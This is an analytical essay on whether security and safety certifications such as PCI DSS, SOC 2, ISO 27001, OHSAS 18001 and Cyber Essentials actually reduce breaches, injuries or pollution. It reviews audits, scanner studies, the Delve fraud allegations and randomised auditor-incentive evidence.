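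The card networks also decide what to do with the result. They typically declare a breached firm non-compliant, which leads to fines and a new certification, according to Digital Transactions' *Target Passed a PCI Inspection Before Breach*. Visa removed Heartland and RBS WorldPay from its list of compliant companies after their breaches. Electronic Payments International, a trade magazine, suggested that Visa may have done this to protect itself from lawsuits. Target told investors that it expected investigators to find it non-compliant, because they nearly always reach that conclusion about breached firms.

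The claim can't be tested if any missing control counts as non-compliance and investigators treat a breach as proof that a control was missing, because no breach could then count against the standard. To test the claim, investigators would have to name the missing control, establish whether it was already missing on the day of the audit, and show that the thieves exploited it. A control that was missing on audit day suggests that the auditor missed a violation, while one that failed later suggests that the retailer's compliance lapsed. If the thieves didn't need a missing control, the standard was weak. Visa's statement gave none of these details.

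The defence of the standard also weakens the case for relying on the certificate. A bank wants to know whether a merchant is protecting cards today, and it can't learn that from the certificate if most certified firms are out of compliance a few months before their next audit.

### Flaws that survive full compliance

Stevens and colleagues avoided the argument about who was compliant by asking what could still go wrong at an organisation that followed a standard completely. They read three American standards for card data, federal tax records and the electric grid line by line, and found 148 security concerns, 46 of them in PCI DSS, the card data standard. Experts who worked with the standards assessed 49 of the concerns. They confirmed 36, thought 10 plausible and rejected 3.

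A single expert assessed 20 concerns about PCI DSS, confirmed 18 and called the other two plausible. "Confirmed" meant that the expert had seen the problem in practice, but not necessarily that a firm had lost data because of it. The researchers prioritized the riskiest concerns, so the confirmation rate may not hold for the 99 that nobody assessed. Still, the study is good evidence that the standard is weak.

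One of the concerns about PCI DSS involves an attack like the Target breach. The standard covered only the part of the network that held card data, so a firm could pass with no security elsewhere, and intruders could start their attack there. The researchers thought such an attack would be rare but very damaging. They heard that version 4 of the standard would cover the whole network, but firms can still reduce the scope of their audit by isolating their card systems.

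Another concern was that the standard set no deadline for fixing weaknesses found in a penetration test, in which a firm has testers attack its systems. An assessor told the team that firms often delay these repairs, then put one or two people on them full-time for the 30 to 40 days before an inspection. This gap produces the pattern Verizon measured, in which firms are at their best on the day of the audit.

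### Scanners that pass what they find

The scanner tests by Rahaman and colleagues show how violations get past the checks. Of the 29 planted flaws that an outside scan could detect, the most thorough service found 21 and the least thorough found 7. When the researchers made only the repairs that each service demanded, the versions of the site that passed still had between 7 and 25 of the flaws.

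Some services saw serious problems and passed the site anyway. All six detected that its database was reachable from the internet, which is grounds for failure under the card industry's scanning guide, but only two required a repair. A $250 service required 13 repairs and a $2,995 service required 10, so paying more did not guarantee a stricter scan. A merchant who just wants a certificate has little reason to choose a stricter service.

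The team found at least one flaw on 94% of the live shopping sites, and two or more that should have prevented certification on 43%. The most common serious flaw, found on 63% of sites, was a failure to check that scripts loaded from elsewhere had not been altered. Others were rarer, with 14% of sites allowing sensitive information to travel unencrypted and 5% leaving a database port open to the internet. The team assumed that most of the sites had passed a scan but could not confirm it for each one.

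### Did PCI DSS hold anyone back?

These cases and studies are good evidence of weak standards, missed violations and lapses, often in combination. None of them shows a compliance ceiling, because none has evidence of what a firm would have done without PCI DSS.

Target comes closest to showing a ceiling. The Senate staff cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that its security team had raised concerns about weaknesses in the tills before the breach, but the staff could not tell whether the company had acted on those concerns. An internal memo showing that Target dismissed them because it had already passed its audit would be strong evidence of a ceiling, but no such memo is public. About a decade before the breach, Target also gave up an early attempt to introduce chip cards, which are harder to counterfeit than magnetic-stripe cards. Its finance chief blamed the cost and the lack of support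 from other companies. PCI DSS is an unlikely cause, because its first version appeared around the same time.

Carr thought that most companies regularly do much more than PCI DSS requires. If he was right, the standard is not a ceiling for most companies. But he offered no figures, and he ran a breached company that wanted to show it took security seriously.

Stevens and colleagues found rules that could discourage better practice. Under PCI DSS, auditors had to run additional checks on certain optional controls, such as automated monitoring for unauthorised wireless devices, only if a firm had them. A firm without the control could not fail these checks, so a cautious manager might decide not to install it. The researchers considered this risk low. An expert who had helped write the electric-grid standards described a stronger deterrent. Power companies that take extra precautions may discover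 violations they would otherwise have missed, and the regulator can fine them even if they report the problem themselves. He believed this encouraged companies to do the minimum, but neither he nor the researchers measured how many had cut back.

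## How much do SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits establish?

SOC 2 and ISO 27001 leave much more to the organisation under audit than PCI DSS does, since an auditor who checks a shop against PCI DSS works from a list the shop didn't write. A hypothetical payroll company can illustrate how much more. It has 60 staff, and its biggest prospective customer won't sign a contract without a SOC 2 report.

### From engagement to SOC 2 report

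The company being audited picks an accounting firm and agrees on a fee. It also chooses which categories the SOC 2 report will cover, at least in theory, according to the accounting firm KSM. If a payroll company chooses only security, its customers won't learn from the report whether it calculates wages correctly, because that falls under processing integrity, a separate category.

Next, the company decides what the system under audit includes. It might include its main payroll application and leave out an older product that a few customers still use. It also chooses the period the audit will cover, which for a first Type II report can be as short as three months. Then it writes the description of the system and lists its controls.

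The auditor designs the tests. One listed control might be that a second engineer approves every software change. The auditor asks the company for a list of all changes in the period, selects perhaps 25 of them and looks for the approvals. A change missing from the company's list can't be in the sample. Small samples can also miss occasional failures. If 5% of changes lacked approval, a random sample of 25 would miss all of them about 28% of the time. If 20% lacked approval, it would miss all of them less than 1% of the time.

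An auditor can give a favourable opinion even when some tests found exceptions, as long as the controls as a whole still meet the criteria. The report lists the exceptions, so customers can judge them. A customer can infer from an honest report that an accountant tested specific controls over a specific period and got the reported results, but can't infer anything about the older product or about whether engineers kept approving changes after the period ended.

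### From engagement to ISO 27001 certificate

The same company might want an ISO 27001 certificate for its European customers. Once it has settled its scope and controls, it first audits itself. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for accredited certification bodies, divides the first outside audit into two stages. In the first, the auditor reads the documents and judges whether the company is ready for the second. In the second, the auditor interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company follows its own process. The company must fix any major failure, such as having no risk assessment, before it gets the certificate, but for a minor one it only needs an acceptable plan. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit at least once a year.

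Under a companion standard, ISO/IEC 27006, the length of an audit depends mainly on how many people work within its scope. The starting figure is about ten auditor-days for 60 people and five for ten people. A 60-person company can therefore roughly halve its audit time by certifying only its ten-person hosting team, whether or not it has a good reason to narrow the scope.

Customers of an ISO 27001-certified company usually receive a short certificate stating the scope, and perhaps also the statement of applicability. They rarely see the auditor's tests or findings, so they have less to go on than a careful reader of a SOC 2 report. They can infer that the company had a working procedure for finding and treating risks within the scope, but they can't tell how much risk its managers decided to accept, and many certificate holders lack basic controls.

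### How software changed the SOC 2 market

SOC 2 spreads from customer to supplier because a company that promises to protect data has to vet its own suppliers, and the easiest way is to ask for their SOC 2 reports. Patrick McKenzie, in *Delve into compliance theatre*, argues that this "viral" design brought many more firms into the scheme and created demand for cheap compliance. A start-up that needs a report to close one deal may care mostly about getting it quickly.

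Dozens of software vendors now serve these companies. Their tools connect to a client's systems and collect evidence automatically, so staff don't have to send the auditor screenshots. This can make an audit better as well as cheaper, since software can check the settings on every laptop instead of a small sample. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, vendors say they have made SOC 2 more accessible, and the auditors interviewed for the article agree that the tools save time.

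Most vendors are not accounting firms, so they can't sign the reports. Some have built networks of small firms that sign them, and their marketing sometimes refers to thousands of reports a year. Terry O'Brien of Schellman, an audit firm, told the journal any five reports from such operations are the same "with a different client logo". Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, said mid-sized accounting firms faced "intense fee pressures". Both men work for firms that compete with the cheap auditors, so they have an interest in making these complaints.

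These networks change the auditor's incentives, because an auditor who upsets a vendor could lose most of its clients at once, rather than the one fee it risks by upsetting a client. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, a guide to professional ethics from April 2026, warns about contracts in which the vendor sells the audit as part of a package, sets the fee or deadline, or charges the auditor for access to the evidence. Some of these terms could stop even a conscientious auditor from doing the job properly.

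### The Delve affair

Delve, a compliance software company founded in 2023, reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). In March 2026, an anonymous employee of a former client, writing as DeepDelver, accused the company in *Delve* (2026) of faking evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for them. The company denies the accusations.

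By DeepDelver's account, Delve first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2, then dropped to $6,000 when the client mentioned a competitor, and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole fee had gone to the penetration test, it would have paid the testers only $30 an hour. DeepDelver says the client received only an automated scan. DeepDelver also alleges that Delve's platform offered ready-made board minutes, risk assessments and security incidents, which clients could accept with a click.

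The broader accusations rest on a leaked spreadsheet with links to audit reports for Delve's clients. In December 2025 someone emailed the clients to warn them that the spreadsheet was open to the public. Kaushik admitted that it had been exposed by mistake, but called the email's other claims false and said the linked reports were drafts. DeepDelver and others analysed the text of 494 SOC 2 reports from the spreadsheet.

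One sentence about security software appears in 493 of the reports, or 99.8%. That percentage doesn't measure how similar the reports are overall. The repeated sentence is weak evidence of fraud because it comes from the system description, which clients supply and often base on a template.

DeepDelver found the same tests and the same results in the auditor's part of all 259 Type II reports. Every report said that the auditor could not test some controls because the client had had no security incidents, no significant changes of staff roles and no departing customers. If each client independently had a 99% chance of losing no customers during the period, the chance that all 259 lost none would be about 7%. With a 95% chance each, it would be about two in a million. If DeepDelver's count is right, somebody almost certainly copied these conclusions from one draft to the next.

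Some drafts contained an auditor's conclusion before the client had provided a signature, a company description or a network diagram. DeepDelver takes this as proof that Delve wrote the conclusions before any auditor saw the evidence. It does prove that somebody wrote them early, but a draft can contain standard wording that an auditor later checks and corrects. The most important evidence is therefore how the signed reports differed from the drafts and what the auditors did in between. DeepDelver alleges that the auditors changed nothing of substance. According to The American Bazaar, the post also claims that more than 99% of recent clients went through two audit firms, which the post calls "part of the same operation". The auditors' working papers could settle whether they properly checked the drafts, but the papers are not public.

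Delve replied that it had "never signed an audit report", and compared itself to tax preparation software, according to a timeline published by Infinity Compliance. This doesn't answer the main allegation, that Delve wrote the conclusions and other people signed them. On 3 April, according to The Tech, the founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" built on fabricated claims and selected screenshots. A day later Delve confirmed that it had parted ways with one of its backers, the start-up investor Y Combinator, which removed Delve from its directory. Kaushik apologised for shortcomings during a period of rapid growth and promised a new network of auditors and free repeat audits. The offer doesn't show that Delve doubted its earlier audits, because it may have been meant to calm customers.

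### What the AICPA has said and done

In a notice on its *System and Organization Controls* page, the AICPA says it is looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor. It promises to act against members who broke professional standards and to help state regulators deal with unlicensed auditors. The notice gives no conclusion, and no official finding on the Delve allegations appears to be public as of December 2026.

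The AICPA has power over accountants, not software companies, so most of its measures concern accountants. In May 2026 it told peer reviewers to look for identical reports and warned them that one SOC 2 file is often not enough. According to the Journal of Accountancy, when a firm's deadlines look unreasonable, reviewers may now compare about five engagements led by different partners. If the engagements match, the reviewer will probably conclude that the audits broke professional standards, and the firm may have to let outsiders review its work. Comparing engagements is a sensible way to catch copied reports, since a template can look good in a single file, but it won't catch an unlicensed auditor who never enrolled in peer review.

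The ethics guide also warns accountants that promises of a "clean audit" or a "100% pass rate" may break the profession's advertising rules, even when a vendor makes them on an accountant's behalf. In the April interview with the Journal of Accountancy, Amy Pawlicki of the AICPA agreed with the interviewer that most SOC reports are done properly, though neither gave any figures. She also said that a fabricated, rubber-stamped report has "zero value". That is true for anyone who wants to know whether data is safe, but such a report may still help the company that bought it win a contract. DeepDelver found that quite a few large customers never opened the report, while stricter ones asked for the penetration test and the latest risk assessment, and several deals fell through as a result.

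### Do auditors' incentives cause false reports?

These problems could arise because companies choose and pay their own auditors, but an incompetent auditor or a vague standard could also lead to a careless report. The best test of the incentive explanation comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires some polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions.

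Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with the state's environmental regulator. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system, while the other 240 hired auditors as before. Under the new system, auditors were assigned to plants at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements soon afterwards. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

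Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution. The independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was not. In response, the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the heaviest polluters made most of the cuts.

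The trial is strong evidence that changing auditors' incentives can make their reports more honest and lead to better practice. The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and bonuses together, so the trial doesn't show how much each contributed. The result may also apply less well to security, because two competent accountants can disagree about whether a control is suitably designed, whereas a second engineer can check a chimney reading by measuring again. Still, much of what DeepDelver alleges concerns plain facts that a second auditor could check, such as whether a board meeting took place.

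False audit readings can also look like evidence of a compliance ceiling. In the trial, most plants were over the legal limit, and their auditors hid this by reporting false readings that clustered just below it. A researcher who had only the auditors' figures might have concluded that clean plants were relaxing to the permitted level.

### Who seeks a seal?

Auditors are only part of the problem, because firms also choose whether to seek a certificate. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, Benjamin Edelman (2011) compared websites displaying a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the sites with the seal as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without it.

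Edelman's explanation is that a site with something to hide gains more from a seal than a site people already trust, so when the requirements are easy to meet, bad sites apply in greater numbers. This could happen without the seal making any site worse. Sites with the stricter BBBOnline seal were slightly more trustworthy than average, which fits this explanation. TRUSTe's checking was also lax for years. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised, and TRUSTe settled.

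SOC 2 probably attracts a different mix of firms, since large customers demand it from good and bad suppliers alike. The same kind of selection could still affect the choice of auditor. If companies with weak security look for the least demanding auditor, the auditor's name may be more informative than the existence of a report. KPMG sells audits, but its *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) gives sound advice in recommending that readers examine a report's scope, testing and findings.

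### Do audited firms have fewer breaches?

There is little good evidence on whether ISO 27001 or SOC 2 reduces breaches. *The ISO/IEC 27001 Information Security Management Standard* (Culot et al., 2021) reviewed about 15 years of academic work on ISO 27001. Much of that work concerns why firms adopt the standard, how they implement it and how it relates to other standards. Some studies examine results, often financial ones. *The Impact of ISO 27001 Certification on Firm Performance* (Hsu, Wang and Lu, 2016) found no clear financial benefit. Financial results are weak evidence about security, because a certificate could prevent breaches without raising profits, and could also raise profits just by attracting customers.

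There is even less evidence on SOC 2. No published study seems to have compared breaches at companies before and after their first SOC 2 report with breaches at similar companies that never had one. Such a study would be hard to do because SOC 2 reports are restricted to selected readers, so researchers can't easily find out who has one, when it began or what it covered. Many breaches also never become public. Companies may seek a report because they have started selling to banks and hospitals, which also makes them more attractive to attackers, so a simple comparison could make a useful audit look harmful. Well-run firms also find it easier to pass, as with PCI DSS, which could make a useless audit look effective.

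### Would these companies have done more?

If DeepDelver's allegations are true, some of those who produced the reports committed fraud, and many of the clients held reports describing practices they didn't have. That isn't a compliance ceiling, because the clients never reached the level the reports described. Many were small companies that wanted a sale and might have done even less about security if no customer had asked.

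A false report could still displace real security work at some companies. Suppose a start-up sets aside $20,000 to hire a security consultant, but buys a $6,000 report instead and believes the job is done. It ends up less secure than it would have been without SOC 2. Staff at DeepDelver's company, by contrast, knew the policies they had adopted were inaccurate but lacked the time to rewrite them. They started the real work only when customers asked questions they couldn't answer with the report.

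An honest audit gives a strong company a subtler reason to commit to less than it usually achieves. Under SOC 2, the auditor tests the controls that the company lists. A company that normally fixes serious software flaws within a week could list a seven-day deadline, but every late repair might appear in the report as an exception. A 30-day deadline is much safer to list. Choosing the easier deadline does no harm by itself, because engineers can keep making repairs within a week. It becomes a ceiling if managers aim only for the 30-day deadline and move people to other work.

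Repair records from before and after a first audit would help show how often this happens. Compliance software collects much of this information every day, but only from its customers, so researchers would also need data from unaudited companies for comparison.

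## Do safety management certificates reduce harm?

Several countries require employers to report workplace injuries and factory pollution, so researchers know far more about these than about data breaches and can follow certified and uncertified sites for years. The certificates in these studies, like ISO 27001 certificates, are based on management-system standards: ISO 9001 (product quality), ISO 14001 (environmental management) and OHSAS 18001 (worker safety, since replaced by ISO 45001). ISO/IEC 42001, for AI, is another management-system standard.

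### A certificate with no performance level

Suppose a warehouse has 12 injuries a year for every 100 workers. Its managers list the hazards, set a target of 11, train staff, investigate every accident and review the results each year, so it can get a safety certificate. A rival has only three injuries per 100 workers, thanks to experienced staff and good equipment, but it can't get a certificate because it keeps few records.

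Martin Cottam, who chairs the ISO committee responsible for ISO 45001, acknowledges this in *ISO 45001* (2022), a podcast from LRQA, which sells certification. A certified organisation must commit to obeying the law and improving over time, but it sets its own targets, so the auditor mostly checks whether it follows its own plan.

Such a system could still prevent injuries, for instance by having managers investigate small accidents and find hazards they would have overlooked. It could also produce paperwork that nobody uses. As with PCI DSS, simply comparing certified and uncertified sites can't show which outcome is more common, because safer firms may be more likely to apply. Researchers also need to know how many injuries the certified sites had before they applied.

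### Worker injuries

The best evidence that certification itself makes workplaces safer comes from *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024), a study of OHSAS 18001 in the United States. Cottam described an earlier draft in the LRQA podcast. Ten large certification bodies gave the researchers the names, addresses and certification dates of just over 1,300 sites. The researchers matched these with injury records from an annual government survey of nearly 230,000 workplaces, which is mandatory for private employers. They compared certified sites with similar uncertified ones before and after certification.

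Safer sites were more likely to adopt the standard. Each additional injury or illness lowered a site's odds of adopting it within two years by 21%, and each additional case serious enough to keep someone off work lowered them by 36%. After certification, the certified sites had 20% fewer injuries and illnesses than the matched group, and 19% fewer that involved time off work. The estimate for the most severe cases was too imprecise to be very useful.

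The 20% figure is fairly convincing, but matching can't rule out every other explanation. A company might appoint an energetic safety manager who reduces injuries and also wants a certificate. Employers also report their own injury figures, and managers with a certificate to protect might discourage staff from reporting injuries. The similar fall in cases involving time off makes underreporting a less likely explanation, since injuries that keep people off work are harder to hide than minor ones.

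A larger Danish study also found that certified workplaces were already safer before certification, but it found no improvement afterwards. Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, compared 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 similar uncertified ones between 2010 and 2018. The certified workplaces had a 14% lower risk of severe accidents two years before certification and a 15% lower risk three years after it. The study also found no decrease in reportable accidents overall.

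Timing or chance could explain why the two results differ. Danish workplaces may have made their improvements while preparing for the audit, so some of the benefit would have come before the certificate. Dyreborg and colleagues mention this possibility, although two years is a long time to prepare. The Danish study could also have missed a modest improvement by chance, because each of its estimates for severe accidents has a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points.

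Another possible reason is that Danish certificates partly replaced government inspections. *Interaction between OHS regulation and OHS certification in Denmark* (Hendriksen, Jørgensen and Jørgensen) describes a 2001 law that subsidised certified firms and exempted them from an initial state inspection. In practice, certification bodies took over the inspection unless someone reported an accident or a work-related illness. A 2005 revision gave OHSAS 18001 the same status as the Danish standards. If this arrangement still applied during their study, Dyreborg and colleagues were comparing private audits with state inspections, and their result could mean that the two worked about equally well. Certified American sites, by contrast, generally had audits in addition to their existing inspections.

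Neither result looks like a compliance ceiling. The American sites were safer than average when they applied, and they improved further. The Danish sites were also safer than average and kept their lead. If certification had led managers to relax, the gap between certified and uncertified workplaces should have narrowed. Some very safe sites may still have cut back on safety, since a few wouldn't show up in an average, but they can't have been typical.

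Smaller or less rigorous studies mostly favour certification. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, followed 211 listed American manufacturers and found that safety improved after certification, especially at firms with complex operations in which one fault can quickly cause another. In British Columbia, employers that passed the province's COR safety audit had lower rates of serious injury, according to IWH's *Study finds COR employers have lower rates of serious injuries*. Christopher McLeod, who led the research, cautioned that it couldn't show whether the programme had caused the difference, but he concluded that the audit was good at identifying safer firms. That can help a company choose a contractor, even if the audit prevents no injuries.

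The firms that seek certification aren't always the safer ones. Cottam mentions two Spanish studies in which the companies that sought certification had worse accident records than those that didn't. A buyer therefore can't assume that a certified supplier was safe before it was certified, although the Spanish companies may have had more to gain from certification because their records were worse.

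There is much less evidence on ISO 45001, which was published in 2018. Cottam thought in 2022 that its extra requirements might make it more effective than OHSAS 18001, but called this speculation. *Making occupational health and safety management systems 'work'* (2020), a review of studies on the older standard, called for more research on the new one. The American results probably apply to ISO 45001 to some extent, because the two standards are similar.

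### A quality standard and its side effects

ISO 9001 is meant to make products consistent, so any effect on injuries is incidental. Written routines could make work safer by reducing improvisation, or they could make it more repetitive and strain people's backs and wrists. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Firms that adopted ISO 9001 were much less likely to go out of business than similar firms that didn't. Among the surviving firms, injury rates fell slightly at the adopters, but their total injury costs did not fall.

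The matching removes some of the selection bias, since it compares adopters with firms that looked similar beforehand. But the difference in survival could still make the comparison understate the benefit of ISO 9001. If struggling firms neglect safety and more of them closed in the uncertified group, the uncertified survivors would be unusually safe. Even so, a slight fall in injuries with no fall in costs suggests that the standard did little to prevent expensive accidents.

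*From Quality Control to Labor Protection* looks at countries instead of firms. Across 92 countries from 1993 to 2012, a 1% increase in ISO 9001 certificates was associated with a 0.04% fall in the injury rate. On that estimate, a country that doubled its certificates would have an injury rate about 3% lower. The association was stronger where labour law was weak, which fits the idea that a private standard helps most where the government requires little. But national figures can't show that injuries fell at the certified firms. A country that is opening to foreign trade might gain certificates and safer jobs at the same time.

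### Pollution under ISO 14001

The evidence on ISO 14001 is more divided. In *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied over 3,000 American facilities that federal law classifies as major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones did, despite the standard's weak monitoring and penalties. In a companion paper on nearly 3,700 facilities, Potoski and Prakash (2005) also found that certified facilities obeyed the law better than they would have without certification.

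Both papers try to account for selection. They control for each facility's record before certification, so a plant that had always been clean doesn't count as a success for the standard. They also use statistical models to correct for unrecorded reasons for joining, but those corrections depend on assumptions that are hard to check and are less convincing than random assignment would be.

Other studies have found no relationship between ISO 14001 and environmental performance. Nemati, Zheng and Hu list several in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance* and suggest that the effect of certification may depend on how much a plant already pollutes. A heavy polluter might seek the certificate to calm the public and attract fewer government inspections. Certification could then do little to reduce its emissions, or even allow them to rise.

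It also matters whether a plant does what its certificate describes. Researchers found no significant difference in performance between ISO 14001 plants as a group and uncertified plants. Certified plants that had implemented the requirements thoroughly did perform better than uncertified ones, while those that had implemented them poorly did not. This doesn't prove that the standard made plants cleaner, because the good implementers may have been better run to begin with. But it does show how plants that comply only on paper can make a scheme look ineffective on average, even if it works where plants follow it.

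In Denmark, *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts* found a similar pattern in a survey of 4,202 workplaces. On average, certified workplaces reported doing more about safety, in both procedures and practical prevention, but a small group of them had plenty of procedures and little prevention. Because workplaces reported their own efforts, the true number with little prevention could be higher.

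### Responsible Care, a scheme without penalties

The American chemical industry created Responsible Care in 1989, after a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. The industry's main trade association required its members to take part. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no required level of emissions. One code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste but let each company decide the amount, so in principle a company could meet it with a programme to save office paper.

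Members assessed themselves every year and sent the results, signed by the chief executive, to the association. Nobody else had to check them. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so by the time King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined the results.

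King and Lenox used federal reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then calculated the emissions expected from a plant of a given size in a given part of the industry. They counted a plant as dirty for its type if it emitted more than expected, so a well-run plant would not look bad just because it was large.

Companies that joined Responsible Care polluted more than expected for their size and sector, and they didn't improve faster than non-members afterwards. They improved more slowly in one set of models, but the difference was no longer statistically significant in a second set that compared each firm with itself over time. The second set relied on limited data, because only companies that joined or left after 1990 could inform the estimate and most members had joined at the start. The evidence that the programme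 failed to speed up improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed members down.

The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members began to improve faster, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have shifted campaigners' attention to companies outside the programme. If members would otherwise have sped up too, the programme held them back. This would resemble a compliance ceiling, although the members were relatively dirty companies and the codes set no level at which to stop.

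A more innocent explanation is that members may have reported their emissions more carefully. This would have made them look dirtier in 1990 than they were, so they would have had fewer easy reductions left to make than the figures suggested. King and Lenox acknowledge this problem and compare each firm with itself partly to address it.

The industry replied that the research described an old version of the programme. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative said that a management system had replaced the codes and that a new compulsory security programme included outside verification. The change was sensible, but it does not change the poor results from the years when members checked themselves.

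### A factory fire and a lost aircraft

In August 2012, the Italian company RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, under SA8000, a standard for working conditions. A local firm had carried out the inspection on RINA's behalf. About three weeks after the certification, a fire at the factory killed more than 250 workers. Many couldn't get out because exits were locked and windows were barred.

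SA8000 requires a safe workplace as well as a management system, so a factory that traps its workers in a fire doesn't meet it. The standard itself was therefore not the main problem. Managers could have locked the doors after the inspectors left, but the bars on the windows had almost certainly been there for much longer than three weeks, and an inspector who accepted them missed a serious violation. A Pakistani court later convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately, but the blocked exits help to explain why so many people died.

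The certificate was meant to show foreign buyers that somebody had checked. A buyer that would otherwise have sent its own inspector may have relied on the certificate instead, in which case a false certificate was worse than none. There is no good evidence on how many buyers did this, or on whether the owners would have provided safer exits without SA8000.

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe. The Ministry of Defence had commissioned a safety case for the Nimrod a few years earlier. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and the work on this one should have identified the danger.

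In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that most people involved in the safety case assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. They used the safety case to document that belief instead of testing it. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, declared the work finished with about 40% of the hazards still marked "open" and another 30% "unclassified". The ministry's project team and its independent adviser, QinetiQ, failed to stop the sign-off. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss.

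This was paper compliance at an organisation with plenty of expertise. It wasn't clearly a ceiling, because the dangerous design was decades old and nobody was about to fix it when the safety case began. The finished document may still have done some harm by making further checks seem unnecessary. Haddon-Cave recommended an independent regulator for military aviation and shorter documents that the people operating the aircraft could understand and use.

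### Why some schemes did better

The most obvious difference between Responsible Care and OHSAS 18001 is that under OHSAS 18001 an outsider visited the sites and could refuse the certificate. That can't be the whole explanation, since Ali Enterprises also had an outside inspection, and Danish workplaces didn't measurably improve after theirs. The trial in Gujarat found that changing how auditors were chosen and paid made them more honest, so outside inspections probably help only if the inspector has a reason to report what is wrong.

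King and Lenox compared Responsible Care with a more successful programme in the American nuclear industry. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. The institute twice passed its own assessment to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down, so operators had good reason to take an unfavourable inspection seriously. The nuclear industry also had advantages that most industries lack, including few companies and little competition between them. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can investigate a firm and impose penalties.

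How hard a program is to join probably affects who applies. Responsible Care, like the TRUSTe privacy seal, had requirements that were easy to meet, which may be why it attracted dirtier firms. OHSAS 18001 required a working safety management system and regular audits. A site that already investigated its accidents could meet those requirements with little extra work, which may be why safer American sites were more likely to apply. The Spanish results show that this pattern doesn't hold everywhere.

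These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the schemes' rules, because the schemes also differed in their industries, countries and laws. A company that buys from certified suppliers can still use the findings by asking each supplier for several years of injury or emissions figures along with the certificate, and checking them against official records where those are public. A supplier like the warehouse with 12 injuries per 100 workers could pass its audit every year, but it would struggle to justify that injury rate to a customer.

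## Do baseline security certificates lift weak organisations?

The American sites that adopted safety certificates were already safer than average. Baseline security schemes instead target the weakest organisations, which may have no security staff and may never have checked whether their software is up to date. If the schemes work as intended, these organisations should gain the most.

### Five controls and 200 flaws

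The five Cyber Essentials controls came from government analysts' study of real attacks on large organisations. Anne W, in *A decade of Cyber Essentials* (2024), a post for the NCSC, adds that the attackers were capable but used ordinary techniques. Basing controls on real attacks is sensible, but it can't show how well the controls work, because the analysts had already seen those attacks when they chose them. In addition, about 70% of basic certificates go to organisations with fewer than 50 staff, which are quite unlike the large organisations in the study.

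For *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (2015), a government-funded study, Such, Vidler and colleagues drew 200 software flaws at random from public lists for 2013 and 2014. They replaced any flaw that an attacker couldn't use widely available tools to exploit over the internet. They also interviewed four small or medium-sized firms, including a finance company and a web developer, and made a paper model of each firm's network. They then judged whether the controls would protect each network from each flaw.

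The controls fully dealt with 131 of the 200 flaws, partly dealt with 61 and did nothing about 8, which were in products that nobody could repair. Nearly all the partial cases depended on the software's maker to issue a fix, so a firm would stay exposed until the fix arrived. Such, Ciholas and colleagues count only the 137 flaws that applied to at least one of the four firms, and report in *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (2019) that the controls fully dealt with 69% of them. Prompt software updates contributed the most.

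Officials usually quote 99% from this work, but that figure counts partial protection as success. Two-thirds is a fairer figure for full protection. The British technology department's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (DSIT, 2024) cites the 2015 report and the 2019 article as separate research, but both analyse the same 200 flaws.

The team also found that a network without the controls would have resisted none of the attacks. Comparing certified firms with that network overstates the benefit of certification, because few firms start with no firewall, no antivirus software and no updates. The study also left out phishing, which means tricking someone into opening a link or giving up a password. Phishing is the most common incident in the UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), where 76% of medium and large businesses reported it.

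The results also assume that firms apply the controls almost perfectly, and Such and colleagues question whether certified firms do. The NCSC reports that only 1.1% of applicants fail, which may be because applicants fix problems before submitting their answers or because assessors accept answers they should query. The abstract of *Mind the security gap* mentions high-profile compromises at organisations that held the certificate at the time, but, as with PCI DSS, these cases can't establish breach rates.

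### What certified organisations report

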